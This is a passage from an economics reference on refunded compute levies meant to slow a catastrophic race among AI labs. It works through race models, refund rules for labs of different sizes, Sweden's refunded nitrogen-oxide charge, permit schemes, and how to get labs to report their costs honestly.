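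The level of risk matters more than any of this. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The calibration stops working below about 11.8 percent, because a risk that small would not hold labs back to 50 percent research even if there were no prize. Labs would also have less to gain from slowing down. If the risk were 10 percent, removing all of it with no other loss would raise a lab's stake by only a ninth.

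### A levy that stops the race

The levy in this part is also this reference's calculation. Suppose all three labs are following the common rule in the high-danger case, and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. Its better chance of the prize is worth κπ(N − 1)/N, or 2.5 percent of its expected stake. It saves 0.25 percent by waiting less. The extra danger costs it only about 0.08 percent, because it counts a third of a hazard that the common rule has already brought down to r. Altogether the lab gains about 2.7 percent, so a levy has to take away the same amount:

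charge per month of earlier arrival = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N of the lab's expected stake

In the high-danger case, a lab with an expected stake of $500 billion (an invented figure) would pay a charge of about $13 billion a month. In the lower-danger case, the charge is about 0.5 percent of the stake. The number of labs hardly affects the charge. With the high-danger figures, it would be 2.4 percent of the stake for two labs and 2.6 percent for four.

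The charge equals the harm that the hurrying lab does to the other two. They lose 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize and about 0.17 percent through extra danger. The rate of 2 in the earlier three-lab example also matched the harm to the other two labs. The full Pigouvian rate would be higher, since Gan leaves out harm to the public.

If the government fixes equal refunds in advance, identical labs get back exactly what they pay. Each then keeps the whole gain, and its expected stake rises from about 0.24 to 0.79, or from about 0.72 to 0.85 in the lower-danger case. If each lab instead got a third of whatever revenue came in, the charge would have to rise by half, as in the earlier example, to 4 percent.

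The formula ensures only that a lab gains nothing by going slightly faster or slower, which would also be true if its pace were the worst nearby option instead of the best. Whether the levy keeps the labs at that pace depends on how the government collects it.

A fixed charge for each month of earlier arrival would fail. Each month of lead increases the lab's stake, so 2.7 percent of that stake is worth more with each further month. A lab that broke even on the first month would profit from the second, and would keep trying to arrive earlier.

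A charge proportional to the lab's research share works better, because each further month of lead takes more compute than the last. At the common rule's pace, the lab would pay about 23 percent of its stake. If it doubled its research share, it would arrive about six months sooner and its stake would rise by at most 17 percent, but its levy would rise by another 23 percent of the original stake. If it halved its share, it would save 11 percent of its stake in levy but lose at least 13 percent. Neither change would benefit the lab, although a lab that could change its research share partway through might find one that would.

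With a charge of this kind, the labs would be better off even if the government kept all the money. Each would have a stake of about 0.61 after paying the charge, compared with 0.24 in the race. In the lower-danger case, each would have 0.82 after paying, compared with 0.72 in the race.

The simplest compute levy, a flat price per operation, would not work in this model. A slow lab does most of its research late, on far bigger machines, so over the whole takeoff it uses about half as many operations as a racing lab. A flat price high enough to stop it from speeding up would make its total bill more than ten times its stake. If the government had promised to refund that much whatever the lab did, the lab would do best to shut down and collect the refund. The price per operation would have to fall as the industry's capacity grew.

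### Where the gain comes from

Waiting 69 months instead of 18 reduces the value of each lab's stake by about 12 percent but raises its chance of surviving the takeoff from 25 to 94 percent. Each lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one third because all of them slow down equally. A lab that slowed down alone would lose most of its chance of winning.

The whole gain still comes from lower risk. If there were no danger, the labs would do best to finish as fast as possible, and a tax would only delay their profits. The race pushes them far beyond the speed that suits them, which is why slowing down can help them so much.

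The levy has to correct for both the danger each lab causes its rivals and the advantage of arriving early. If it charged a lab only for that danger, at whatever level the danger had reached, racing labs would cut research to 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. A levy that cancelled only the advantage of arriving early would lower the chance to 12 percent, and one that did both would lower it to 6 percent.

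The share of the improvement that comes from ending the contest therefore depends on which problem you fix first. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the improvement to ending the contest in the high-danger case and 44 percent in the lower-danger case.

### A similar result for automation

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) prove that a refunded tax works for a different kind of race. Firms in their model replace workers with AI to save on wages. The workers are also the firms' customers, so each layoff reduces sales across the industry, but the firm that lays off the worker bears only its share of the loss.

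Their illustrative example has three firms. A task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. Each layoff cuts the industry's sales by $35, and the firm responsible bears about $12 of that loss. Tasks get steadily harder to automate, which adds a cost that rises from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm ends up automating 58 percent of its tasks, although each would earn the most if all three stopped at 35 percent.

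| | Tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 58% | $3.40 |
| Tax of $23.33 per automated task, no refund | 35% | −$2.04 |
| The same tax, refunded | 35% | $6.13 |

The tax equals the sales that other firms lose from a layoff. By Proposition 5 in the paper, this tax with a lump-sum refund gives every firm exactly the profit it would earn if the firms cooperated perfectly. Workers also gain, because more of them keep their jobs. The firms here gain only if the tax is refunded, whereas Gan's labs would gain even without a refund, because a catastrophe would destroy everything a lab has and avoiding it is worth more than the tax.

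The paper also covers AI that produces more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then expects to take customers from its rivals by automating faster. They all automate faster, so nobody's market share changes, but each firm still has that incentive and the original tax rate is too low to offset it. A compute levy that ignored this competition for market share would be too low for the same reason.

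An agreement between the firms would be a poor substitute for the tax. If two of the three cooperated, they would automate 47 percent of their tasks, still well above 35, and the third would stay at 58. Even an agreement among all the firms would be hard to maintain, because they cannot see how much their rivals have automated and each would earn more by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a tax authority, unlike a rival, can demand payroll and purchasing records.

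### Why labs that want to slow down keep racing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a problem in which no lab could risk slowing down alone.

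The table shows why, using Gan's numbers for the high-danger case. The stakes are again this reference's own calculation. "One lab" is the lab whose behaviour differs in the second and fourth rows.

| | One lab's stake | Each rival's stake | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.24 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% alone | 0.19 | 0.51 | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.79 | 0.79 | 6% |
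| One lab breaks the rule and goes to 3.1% | 1.36 | 0.43 | 16% |

A lab that slows down alone makes the world safer and its rivals much richer, but ends up worse off than in the race. Its rivals slow down a little in response, cutting research from 50 to 35 percent, but the risk still falls only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule.

Breaking an agreement is tempting and could be hard to detect. The lab in the last row puts only 3.1 percent of its compute into research, which gives it about an 85 percent chance of the prize. Its rivals would then have little reason to keep to the agreement.

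In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps, whose division fits this analysis well. Anthropic committed alone to the first, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and would not by itself slow the company down. The second step includes limits on the rate of AI progress, and for that he wanted the companies in democratic countries to act together, with government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

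Other labs responded warmly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that its internal controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

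Gan concludes from the model that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work, though a faster race would undo part of that benefit.

The accord does not prove the model, because a White House that wanted a slower pace might have got one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' motives are also open to doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. A leader may like a slowdown because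 it preserves the lead, a motive that identical labs cannot have.

An article in Lawfare quotes a more specific offer from a leading company, which expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. A lab in Gan's model should feel the same way about a common rule, though agreeing to a pause is easier than agreeing to pay a tax. The article also argues that antitrust law is an obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. Amodei wants a waiver for this reason. A tax would probably avoid the problem, because each lab could respond to the price without making an agreement with its rivals.

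By November, Amodei was asking for a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with measures to slow the frontier more generally (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). For identical labs, a well-enforced speed limit at the common rule's pace would give each lab the same 0.79 as a refunded levy, with no money changing hands. So the case for a levy over a limit has to rest on the revenue or on differences between real labs.

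## Refund rules when labs differ

When labs are identical, a refund that satisfies one satisfies them all. But real labs differ in how much compute they use, their position in the race and how much money they have. Even a regulator that knew all this would need a refund rule that covers every lab's losses and leaves every lab with a reason to cut back on compute.

### Three labs of different sizes

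Suppose the three labs in the earlier example earn 15c − c², 12c − c² and 9c − c² billion dollars from c units of compute. Each unit still does $1 billion of harm to every lab and $3 billion to the public. Without a levy, the labs use 7, 5.5 and 4 units. A levy of $2 billion per unit makes each lab cut one unit, to 6, 4.5 and 3, and they pay $12 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

Each lab gives up 2 in profit and gains 3 from the lower risk, so it is 1 better off before paying the levy. It therefore breaks even with a refund 1 less than its levy, which is 11 for the large lab, 8 for the middle lab and 5 for the small lab. These refunds add up to 24, and the treasury has 27, so a regulator that can set a separate refund for each lab can leave all three better off. The formula that Jalota and colleagues use for drivers would give each lab its break-even refund plus a share of the remaining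 3.

A government might still prefer a general rule to avoid lobbying over each company's figure. The table shows how much each lab would gain or lose compared with no levy.

| How the treasury shares the revenue | Large lab | Middle lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| By past compute | +0.45 | +1 | +1.55 |
| By current compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By safety spending, before any benefit from the safety work | −8 | −5 | −2 |

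Equal refunds leave the large lab worse off at every levy rate. It uses 1.5 units more than the average, so its levy exceeds its refund by 1.5 times the rate, while its gain from everyone cutting back is always less than the rate.

Refunds in proportion to past compute work much better. The large lab pays 12 and gets back 11.45, and the small lab pays 6 and gets back 6.55. This rule leaves all three labs better off at any rate up to about 2.6. A rate of 2.6 would capture about three quarters of the total gain available to the labs and the public. If each lab's refund is set separately, the limit rises to 4, the same as for identical labs.

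Refunds in proportion to each lab's current compute cancel the tax, just as an hourly refund would cancel the bar's tax. The labs then go back to using 7, 5.5 and 4 units of compute.

### New labs and closing labs

Equal refunds also reward anyone who can qualify as a lab. If somebody registers a fourth lab that buys no compute, each refund drops from 9 to 6.75. The new lab collects 6.75 and pays no levy, while the middle lab goes from 1 better off to 1.25 worse off. The large lab could also gain by splitting into two companies, which would together collect 13.5 in refunds and pay only 12 in levy.

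Refunds for past compute avoid this because a new company has none. But a real newcomer the size of the small lab would pay 6 a year and get nothing back. Both labs would face the same price for their next unit of compute, so in theory the older lab would have no reason to undercut the newcomer. The older lab would still have $6.55 billion more to spend each year, and investors would probably notice.

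The regulator also has to decide whether a lab that closes keeps its refund. If the refund stops, a failing lab will stay open as long as its yearly losses are smaller than its refund. If the refund continues, it gives the lab no reason to stay open, but the government pays a company that no longer trains anything.

### The rush to build up past compute

A refund based on past compute is fixed only if the measurement period has ended when the government announces the rule. Suppose the government instead announces that next year's compute will determine each lab's share of the refunds for the following five years. Each extra unit of compute a lab uses next year then raises its refund in all five years.

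By this reference's calculation, total compute next year would rise from 16.5 to 22.5 units. The levy removes 3 units a year once it starts, so the rush would undo two years of cuts. The rush would also narrow the gap between the labs' shares. The large lab's refund would fall to 10.6, less than the 11 it needs, leaving it worse off than with no levy.

To prevent manipulation, the regulator could base refunds on compute use in a year before anyone expected a levy, but frontier AI changes so quickly that old records soon become a poor guide. Suppose two labs used the same amount of compute two years ago, and one has since doubled its use each year while the other has tripled it. The second now uses 2.25 times as much as the first, but both would get the same refund. The regulator therefore has to choose between a recent year that labs can manipulate and an older one that shortchanges whichever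 lab has grown fastest.

### Refunds for output: the Swedish charge

Sweden has refunded a pollution charge according to current output since 1992. The charge covers nitrogen oxides, which form when boilers and turbines burn fuel, and which acidify soil and water. The Swedish EPA's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) reports the results for 2024. Plants paid 50 kronor for each kilogram they emitted, about 573 million kronor in all. After allowing for administrative costs and reserves, the agency had about 561 million to return. It divided this by the 65,217 gigawatt-hours of useful energy that the plants had produced, which gave a refund of 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. Each plant's position was therefore

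net receipt = 8.61 × megawatt-hours produced − 50 × kilograms emitted

A plant got back more than it paid if it emitted less than about 0.172 kilograms per megawatt-hour. One that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours and emitted 10,000 kilograms would pay 500,000 kronor and get back 861,000. The scheme returns nearly all the money, but in 2024 302 production units paid more than they got back, and 113 got back more than they paid. Power and heating plants gained 34.7 million kronor as a group, and waste incinerators gained 16.6 million. Pulp and paper mills lost 42.6 million, and the wood industry lost 22.7 million.

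Sweden's refunded NOx charge seems to have reduced emissions. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, report that average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent between 1992 and 1998 at the roughly 200 plants first covered. Plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 entered with emission rates similar to those of the original plants in 1992, and their rates immediately began to fall. This timing suggests that the improvement did not come only from better technology spreading everywhere. Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues (2015), in *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden*, also find that the scheme significantly affected the adoption of equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion.

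Emissions per unit of energy are now about 57 percent lower than in 1992, but progress stalled in the 2010s. Between 2000 and 2024, emissions per megawatt-hour fell 29 percent, but the plants produced 27 percent more energy, so their total emissions fell only 10 percent. The refund probably explains little of the growth in energy production, since Sterner and Höglund estimate that the same charge without a refund would have cut output by only 2 to 3 percent.

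For AI, total compute may matter much more than compute per sale. A lab that received a refund for each dollar of sales would have reason to sell more, and it might train bigger models to do so. The regulator would also have to define output. Sweden could measure output in energy for both paper mills and power stations, but counting tokens would reward a lab for selling huge numbers of cheap tokens. A lab still training its first product would have no output and would get no refund.

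With so few labs, the refund would also weaken the levy, as equal shares of the revenue did for identical labs. Sterner and Höglund show that for a company with a share s of total output, a charge of t works like one of t(1 − s). Most of Sweden's 288 facilities have tiny shares, so the refund barely weakens the charge for them. If the three labs' shares of sales matched their shares of compute, a levy of 2 would work like one of 1.1 for the large lab, 1.3 for the middle lab and 1.6 for the small one. The large lab, whose training is probably the most dangerous, would have the least reason to cut back. Fixing the total refund in advance would again solve this, but labs would still have an incentive to sell more.

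The Swedish scheme has had some trouble with entry and exit too. Nuclear plants would have collected refunds without emitting anything, so the agency keeps them out. A compute levy would need a similar rule for companies that sell services built on another company's model. Some dirty plants also seem to have held their production just below the threshold for joining. When the agency lowered the threshold from 50 to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996, fifteen plants entered with production between 50 and 55, and some of them may have been keeping it under 50 before. They accounted for only about 2 percent of the emissions covered, but a lab just above a compute threshold would have far more money at stake than the operator of a Swedish boiler.

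### Refunds for safety work

The regulator could try to combine the refunds with the safety fund by sharing the 27 among labs in proportion to their safety spending. Each lab then spends more to take a bigger share from the others. If the research is worth nothing to the labs themselves, they stop when each spends 6 and gets back 9.

This rule produces 18 of safety work, but it leaves every lab worse off unless that work lowers the risk. To be no worse off, the large lab would need a risk reduction worth 8 to it, which is more than half of the 13.5 it still loses from the remaining danger. The rule also gives labs a reason to relabel other work as safety research, because a lab that reclassified 6 of ordinary engineering would collect the same refund as one that did 6 of new safety work.

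The regulator could reward results instead. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks. That would avoid paying for relabelled work, but labs could train their models to pass these tests without making them safer in other situations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a deposit that a company gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. That might work well for ordinary accidents. But a company that could cause a catastrophe already stands to lose far more than its deposit, so the deposit would add little incentive to prevent one.

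### Free permits

A permit scheme can produce the same result as a levy with a fixed refund. Suppose the government issues permits for 13.5 units of compute in proportion to past use. The large lab gets 5.73, the middle lab 4.5 and the small lab 3.27. The large lab wants to use 6 units, so it buys permits for another 0.27 from the small lab at a price of 2 per unit. All three labs end up exactly as well off as with refunds for past compute. If the government instead gives each lab permits for 4.5 units, the results match those of equal refunds.

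This assumes that no lab can influence the permit price. Hepburn, Quah and Ritz (2012), in *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations*, make the same assumption for carbon, where permits trade across many industries. They warn that the assumption fails when the permit market is not much broader than the market for the companies' products. The three-lab example has one buyer and one seller, and they are competitors. The small lab might refuse to sell because the permit would help a rival. The large lab might buy permits it didn't need to stop the others from using them.

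*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, describes two ways to hand out free permits. "Grandfathering" multiplies each company's past use by a fraction below one (0.82 in the three-lab example). "Benchmarking" bases permits on a company's current output and a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output. An "assistance factor" can also raise or lower a company's allocation. Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI cheaper and cleaner to run, and benchmarking suits that aim. For limiting dangerous training, it has the same drawback as the Swedish refund, because a lab that sells more gets more permits.

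Free permits also raise little money. About 250 Dutch industrial companies pay a carbon levy but receive free allowances that now cover 96 percent of their emissions. NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026) reports that the levy produced net revenue for the first time in 2025, an estimated €37 million to €97 million. The government plans to scrap it because of concerns about competitiveness. A compute levy that exempted 96 percent of past use could still discourage additional training, but it would leave hardly anything for a safety fund.

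The government could sell the permits instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and give citizens the revenue as a dividend. Auctioning permits would raise far more money for the public, but it would abandon the promise to leave the labs no worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also prefer to send the money to the people harmed, noting that refunding their automation tax to firms would reward the companies that automate and leave displaced workers uncompensated.

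### How much compensation companies need

Studies of carbon policy suggest that companies often need much less than a full refund, because their customers pay part of the cost. *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (Bovenberg and Goulder, 2000) simulates a carbon tax of $25 a ton in the United States. The tax raises the price of coal by 54 percent and lowers the value of coal companies by about 28 percent. The government could prevent that loss by giving the coal industry only 4.3 percent of its permits free. The figure for oil and gas is 15 percent.

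If the coal industry got all of its permits free, its companies would be worth about eleven times as much as before. The policy forces the industry to produce less, so the price of coal rises, and free permits let the companies keep the extra money. Refunding every dollar of a tax to the companies that pay it can therefore leave them far better off than they were before the tax.

Hepburn and colleagues study industries with only a few companies, which is closer to the AI case. In an invented example, three identical companies each sell 20 units at $40, and each unit costs $20 to make. A charge adds $4 to the cost of each unit. In the standard model of competition between a few large companies, the price rises to $43 and each company sells 19 units. Each pays $76 in charges, but its profit falls by only $39, from $400 to $361. A refund of about half the charge would make up for the loss.

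More generally, when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each of N such companies has constant costs, the free permits they need cover at most 2/(N + 1) of their original emissions. That is half for three companies and a third for five. A monopolist needs close to 100 percent for a small charge, because it was already charging its most profitable price. In the paper's better-known result, the limit for the whole industry is the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the companies' squared market shares. Under the same cost assumption, this result applies only when the index is at least 2/(N + 1), so it does not apply to three labs of similar size.

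An average for the industry can hide large differences between companies. With straight-line demand and constant costs, Hepburn and colleagues' formula for a small charge is

share of original emissions to cover = 2 × [1 − (sum of all companies' emissions per unit of output) / ((N + 1) × this company's emissions per unit)]

Suppose two labs each use 1 unit of compute for every unit of sales, and a third uses 3. To be no worse off, the third lab would need free permits for 117 percent of its original compute. The other two would gain even if they had to buy every permit, because the levy would raise their rival's costs much more than their own. According to the paper, giving every company the same proportion of free permits will almost inevitably pay some too much and others too little.

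The coal result probably doesn't apply to AI training. A carbon tax makes every ton of coal more expensive to sell, so the price rises at once. A lab trains a model once and then sells its output many times, so a training levy doesn't raise the cost of answering another user. The lab might be able to charge more later if every company released new models less often, but it couldn't count on that in the first year. In the three-lab example, which has no price increase, the labs need 24 of the 27 back, or 89 percent. I expect the true figure to be closer to that than to 4 percent. Any money that higher prices free up for a safety fund would come from the labs' customers.

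### When the levy changes who is winning

The refunds so far cover money that labs pay or fail to earn. In a contest, the levy can also change a lab's chance of winning, and its design determines whether it helps or hurts the leader. A flat levy made each of the three unequal labs cut one unit, so the large lab's share of compute rose from 42 to 44 percent. Slowing every lab by the same proportion would also favour the leader, because at half speed a six-month lead becomes a year. In Gan's model of the race, that would raise the leader's chance of the prize from 44 to 55 percent and lower the chance of each of two equally placed rivals from 28 to 22 percent. A tax that rises steeply with the size of a training run would work against the leader.

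If the levy wiped out the leader's advantage, compensating the leader could be very expensive. In Gan's calibration, the prize is worth 1.5 times the average lab's stake, so losing a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals would cost the leader a third of that stake, even without a catastrophe.

Lower risk makes up for that only if the race was dangerous enough. These figures are this reference's own and assume the same danger as for identical labs. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader's expected stake would rise from 0.32 to 0.79. With a 25 percent chance, it would fall from about 0.95 to 0.85. The levy would take another 0.03, so the leader would need a refund of about 0.13. The levy would raise only about 0.1 from all three labs, so even giving the leader all of it would not be enough.

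The two laggards could make up the difference out of their own gains, about 0.25 each, from the lower risk and better odds. Jalota and colleagues allow negative refunds, meaning fixed fees, so their formula could charge the laggards and pay the leader. It would be hard to persuade voters that small labs should compensate the biggest one for a lower chance of winning.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when a leader would voluntarily give up its lead. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see the other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

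Two outcomes can be equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. In one, both firms race forever. In the other, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety slows down, the follower races until it catches up, and both then keep pace with safety. Only racing is an equilibrium if the danger is low enough, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is if the danger is high enough.

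The model has no levy, but one of its numerical examples with intermediate danger can show what a levy would have to achieve. The leader starts level with safety and earns 35 percent more than the follower. The table gives the value of each firm's future profits divided by its starting rate of profit. The first row comes from Fudenberg and Koh's equations, and the other two are this reference's calculations.

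| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows and follower catches up | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both slow equally and the gap stays | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Both firms prefer either kind of slowdown to a race, but they disagree about which kind is better. The leader gains 7 percent if the follower catches up and 16 percent if the gap stays. The follower gains 36 percent by catching up. A levy that preserved the gap would leave both firms better off than racing, even with no payment for lost rank. It would also protect the leading company, which critics of a government slowdown fear, as Fudenberg and Koh note.

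The bigger the leader's lead, the more it loses if the follower catches up. Once the leader earns more than about 2.4 times as much as the follower, it does better by racing than by slowing down at once and letting the follower draw level. If it earned 4.5 times as much, slowing down would cost it about 2.4 percent of the value of its business, and a levy that made it slow down would have to include that loss in its refund.

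If the danger is low enough, two tied firms both do better by racing than by pacing. If a tax then made them pace, no division of the revenue could leave both as well off as before, because together they would have lost more than they gained. The public would have to pay the difference.

### Cash, other businesses and chips

Even a large enough refund can leave a lab worse off if it arrives late. Suppose the large lab has to pay its charge of 12 one year before it receives its refund of 11.45, and borrows the money at 15 percent. The interest of 1.8 exceeds its gain of 0.45. A lab with plenty of cash would lose much less. Sweden largely avoids this problem by settling only the difference between each plant's charge and its refund. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, net payers receive their bills in September of the following year, and the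 agency then passes the money on to the plants with low emissions. Under this system, the large lab would owe 0.55 instead of 12 upfront.

A cash refund can also speed up a lab that is short of money. In the standard theory, a fixed refund doesn't affect how much compute a lab buys, but a lab that couldn't borrow enough might spend the refund on training it couldn't otherwise afford. Equal refunds would be the riskiest rule in this respect because they would send the small lab 3 more than it paid, all of it from the large lab.

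Some labs belong to companies with other large businesses. Google could lose its advertising business in a catastrophe, so it may value lower risk more than a company that only does AI. If lower risk were worth 4 to the large lab instead of 3, its break-even refund would fall from 11 to 10. But a company whose other businesses depended on having the best AI could lose more than the prize by falling behind. A regulator that looked only at the AI division would miss both effects.

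Labs also differ in how easily they can use fewer chips for training. A lab that owns its chips can use them to serve customers instead. One that has signed a long contract for training capacity may have to keep paying for chips it no longer needs, unless it can reuse them or rent them out. In Bovenberg and Goulder's model, coal companies lose value because they can't easily move their equipment to other industries. Data centres are much easier to repurpose than coal mines, so the loss on owned chips should be smaller. But some owners rent chips to rival labs and would lose income when those rivals cut back.

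The refund rule must specify whether past compute on rented chips is credited to the lab that ran the training or to the cloud company that owns the chips. If the lab gets the credit, the cloud company receives nothing for its lost rent. If the cloud company gets it, a lab that rents all its chips pays the levy through higher bills but receives no refund.

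## What the regulator cannot see

The break-even refunds of 11, 8 and 5 in the three-lab example came from formulas for each lab's profit. A real regulator would have to estimate such refunds from the labs' records and whatever the labs chose to tell it. The error it can tolerate depends on how much the levy benefits the labs.

### How accurate the refunds have to be

In *Pigou Creates Losers*, Sallee derives a test for this. Call a party's burden everything the tax costs it before any refund or benefit, and call the gap between its burden and its refund the error. A Pareto improvement is impossible if

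average size of the errors > 2 × average benefit − average funding gap

The funding gap is the average burden minus the average revenue. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the gap is zero and the government pays out all the revenue. A person loses if their refund falls short of their burden by more than their benefit from the policy, so if no one is to lose, the shortfalls can't add up to more than the total benefit. Since total refunds equal the total burden, the overpayments add up to the same amount as the shortfalls. The errors in both directions can therefore add up to at most twice the total benefit.

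Sallee applied the test to a tax of 10 cents a gallon on petrol and diesel, using spending data from 197,668 American households surveyed between 1996 and 2016. He assumed that drivers bear the whole tax, that a 10 percent price rise cuts consumption by 4 percent, and that a ton of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage. The average household's burden is then $91 a year, of which it pays $90 in tax, and the lower emissions are worth $8.30. With these figures, the test allows an average error of about $15.60.

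He then tried to predict each household's burden from its size, its members' ages, its state, whether it was urban, and its income. The predictions were off by about $44 on average, nearly three times what the test allows, and 37 percent of households were left worse off overall. Machine learning, with 3,352 variables to choose from, only reduced the average error to $43. Adding the number of cars and the household's energy bills cut it to about $39, but paying people more for owning more cars would weaken the tax.

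Targeted refunds also left about as many households worse off as equal refunds did, though by smaller amounts. The number fell sharply only when Sallee assumed that the tax did much more good. When he assumed $2 of harm per gallon instead of 31 cents, and drivers twice as responsive to price, about 6 percent of households still lost. His main estimate was already generous, because it counts the whole world's benefits from lower emissions as gains to American drivers.

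The same test works for the three unequal labs. At a levy of 2, their burdens (levy plus lost profit) are 14, 11 and 8, their average benefit from lower risk is 3, and the funding gap is 2. The average error can therefore be at most 4. Equal refunds of 9 give errors of 5, 2 and 1, which average 2.7. These refunds pass the test, but the large lab loses 2. Passing means only that the total benefit could cover the shortfalls if it went to the right labs.

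Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If each unit of compute harmed each lab by 0.1 instead of 1, the benefit would fall to 0.3 and the funding gap to 1.1. The permitted error would then be negative, so even a regulator with perfect information could not protect every lab without outside money.

### A few labs instead of millions of households

A government could audit every frontier lab's chip purchases, cloud bills, payroll and past revenue, whereas it can't interview every driver. Sallee notes that governments normally use historical records to hand out pollution permits to firms, and that doing the same for households is harder to imagine.

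Much of what determines how much a lab loses from the tax isn't in those records. The value of its next model depends on sales that haven't happened. Its research plans matter because a lab that expects to need half as much compute next year loses less from the tax. Its lead depends partly on how far its rivals have got, which it doesn't know either. An auditor could check that a lab gave the regulator the same forecasts as its board, but a lab that expected the audit could tailor its board papers to it.

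These forecasts can be worth more than the levy. In Gan's model, doubling a six-month lead raises a lab's chance of the prize from 44 to 55 percent. The prize is worth 1.5 times the average lab's stake, or $750 billion if that stake is $500 billion. By this reference's calculation, the extra 11 percentage points are then worth more than $80 billion before allowing for catastrophe. A lab that expected the levy to wipe out its lead would have that much to gain from persuading the regulator that its six-month lead was a year.

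Petrol use in Sallee's study is hard to predict, but the households don't mislead anyone about it. The regulator has fewer labs to assess and better records on each, but every lab has lawyers, forecasts and a direct interest in what the regulator concludes.

### What a lab gains by exaggerating

Suppose the regulator asks each lab what compute is worth to it, works out the break-even refunds and divides the leftover 3 equally. If the labs answer honestly, they get refunds of 12, 9 and 6. But the middle lab could overstate the value of each unit by 1.5. The regulator would then expect it to buy 5.25 units and promise it a refund of 10.5. The lab would still buy 4.5 units, pay 9 in tax and keep the extra 1.5. If all three labs did this, the government would owe 31.5 and collect 27.

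Even if the regulator cancels the refund of any lab whose purchases don't match its claims, the middle lab can still gain by exaggerating. It can buy the extra 0.75 units to match its claim, which costs it about 0.56 and still leaves it 0.94 ahead. Its best move is to exaggerate by 2 and buy 5.5 units, exactly what it bought with no levy. Checking claims against purchases ties the refund to current compute, which cancels the tax. Each lab gains 1 by doing this alone, but if all three do it, each ends up 1 worse off than if they had all been honest.

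Claims about the future are even harder to check. Suppose the middle lab says the levy will also make it lose a lead worth 3. Its break-even refund then appears to rise from 8 to 11, which uses up all the leftover money. It collects 11 instead of 9, and the other two labs get 1 less each. If all three make the same claim, the refunds they seem to need total 33, against revenue of 27. A regulator that had promised not to hurt any lab would have to abandon a levy that would have benefited all three.

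Dividing the revenue more cleverly would not help. *Pigou Creates Losers* points out that once the tax is in place, a larger refund for one party means a smaller one for another, and every party wants more regardless of how much the tax actually hurts it. Letting people opt out of both the tax and the refund also fails, because the losers leave, the revenue shrinks, and some of those who remain become losers too. To get honest answers, the regulator has to let the answers affect something besides the refund, such as how much compute each lab can buy.

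### Paying for honest answers

Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, designed an auction of pollution licences in which every firm does best by telling the truth, whatever the others do. For compute, it would work like this:

1. Each lab submits a schedule showing how much compute it would buy at each price.
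2. The regulator has its own supply schedule, in which the price of another unit equals the harm that unit does. For each lab, it subtracts the other labs' bids from that supply and sells the lab compute at the price where its own bid meets what is left.
3. The regulator pays back part of the money, so that the lab's net payment equals the harm its purchase does to everyone else, including rivals who get less compute as a result.

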